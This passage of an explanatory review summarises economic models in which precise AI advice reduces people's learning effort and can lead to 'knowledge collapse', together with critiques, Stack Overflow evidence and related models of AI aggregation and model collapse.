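| 83% | 1% | 56% | 0.46 |
| 84% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first generation to get the 84 per cent advice is better off, with a payoff of 0.77. But it makes only about a twelfth as much effort as before, so it leaves less general knowledge behind. That makes effort less worthwhile for the next generation, which makes even less. Acemoglu and colleagues call the end point *knowledge collapse*, where the AI's advice is as accurate as ever but nobody can use it.

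### When knowledge collapses

For collapse to occur from any starting point, the advice must be more precise than some threshold, which is just above 83 per cent in the example. Effort must also respond strongly to its reward, with an elasticity above 4 (the example uses 5). An elasticity of 4 means that a 10 per cent fall in the reward for extra effort cuts effort by about a third (0.9⁴ = 0.66).

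The figure of 4 comes from the case where general knowledge is scarce. For small X, the chance of getting the general part right is proportional to √X, so with an elasticity of ε, effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). Replacing outdated knowledge takes effort proportional to X². If ε is more than 4, effort shrinks faster than the amount needed as X falls, and general knowledge falls toward zero.

With an elasticity above 4 and advice below the threshold, whether the community keeps its general knowledge depends on how much it starts with. At 82 per cent in the example, it keeps that knowledge only if people begin with more than about a one-in-four chance of getting the general part right. Better advice raises the starting chance needed. With an elasticity below 4, general knowledge always recovers from a low start, but better advice still reduces it, and the long-run payoff still falls towards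 zero as the advice approaches perfection.

In both cases, the long-run payoff peaks at a single level of AI precision, under a mild condition on how much people initially know about their own case. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who can make the AI's advice less precise. The best such policy withholds the advice until general knowledge has built up, then allows it up to the precision at the peak, about 76 per cent in the example. They judge policies by the average payoff over an endless future, so losses during the first phase do not count.

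Sharing what people learn more widely, which would raise the 100 in the example, always raises the long-run payoff and makes collapse less likely. But the precision that triggers collapse rises only logarithmically with the amount of sharing. In the example, each tenfold increase in sharing would eventually add about 0.9 to it.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured how strongly people's learning responds to the quality of machine answers, the elasticity on which the conclusions depend. It probably varies a great deal. Doctors and engineers may go on learning even if a machine answers well, because they are liable for their work and have licences and reputations to protect.

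Their second objection is that AI can add to general knowledge. AlphaFold's predicted protein structures are available to every biologist, and an assistant can help a programmer turn a private fix into public documentation. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI creates new knowledge where a machine can check the results, as in formal proofs. They show that a fixed flow of such knowledge prevents general knowledge from collapsing completely, though better advice still lowers the level at which it settles. If AI also improves the pooling of what people learn, their conclusions hold only if that improvement isn't too fast.

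Even a small flow of general evidence from AI makes a large difference. In the example, with 84 per cent advice, the long-run payoff is 0.55 instead of 0 if AI adds 1 per cent as much general evidence as people produced before it arrived. If AI adds 5 per cent, the payoff is 0.65, the same as without AI. If the flow also grows as AI improves, as Kallel and El Louadi expect, better advice need not reduce general knowledge.

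The extra evidence could equally come from people. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model assumes identical generations that never overlap, made up of people who all want the same things. If one person in a hundred kept working as hard as before, the payoff would also rise from 0 to about 0.55. This is close to Ali's condition that somebody must be able to learn at almost no cost. Total collapse therefore seems to depend on special assumptions, but a smaller loss of general knowledge doesn't.

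Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that anyone could cap the accuracy of AI, since no company wants to make its product worse and governments would find a joint limit hard to enforce. They prefer to strengthen the institutions that pool and check human knowledge, such as universities and open repositories, an approach the model also supports.

### Fewer public questions

The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, which found that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and regions where access was restricted. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

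These studies show that people contribute less in public, as the model predicts, but they don't show whether people know less as a result. Some of the same reasoning may now take place in private chats and on company websites. People may also use the time they save to solve harder problems and share the solutions. Determining whether knowledge has been lost would require data on private as well as public activity.

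### AI that learns from the people it advises

In the collapse model, the AI's accuracy is fixed. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a system that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them, so its next round of training data reflects its own influence. The paper builds on the *DeGroot model*, in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. It measures how far long-run beliefs are from those that would make the best possible use of everyone's information.

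If the system updates slowly enough, some range of training weights reliably improves learning across different settings, but no such range exists if it updates too fast. Systems trained on local data or on a single topic improve learning in every setting studied. Replacing several of these systems with one global system worsens learning about at least one part of what people are trying to learn.

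Two other models show how copying an AI can fail to help a group. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and others of *Rogers' paradox*. Copying takes less effort than learning for oneself, so it spreads until it no longer has an advantage, and the group gains nothing on average. The group also gained nothing when people could copy an AI that tracked the population average, unless those whose copying had failed could then learn for themselves.

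Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, let people do their share of a joint task themselves, hand it to AI, or do nothing. The AI gets worse as more of its training data comes from AI, a process called *model collapse*. Each person's decision to use AI can be sensible, yet the group can end up worse off than before AI existed. The size of the loss depends on how fast the AI deteriorates and how strong people's reasons were to do the work without AI.
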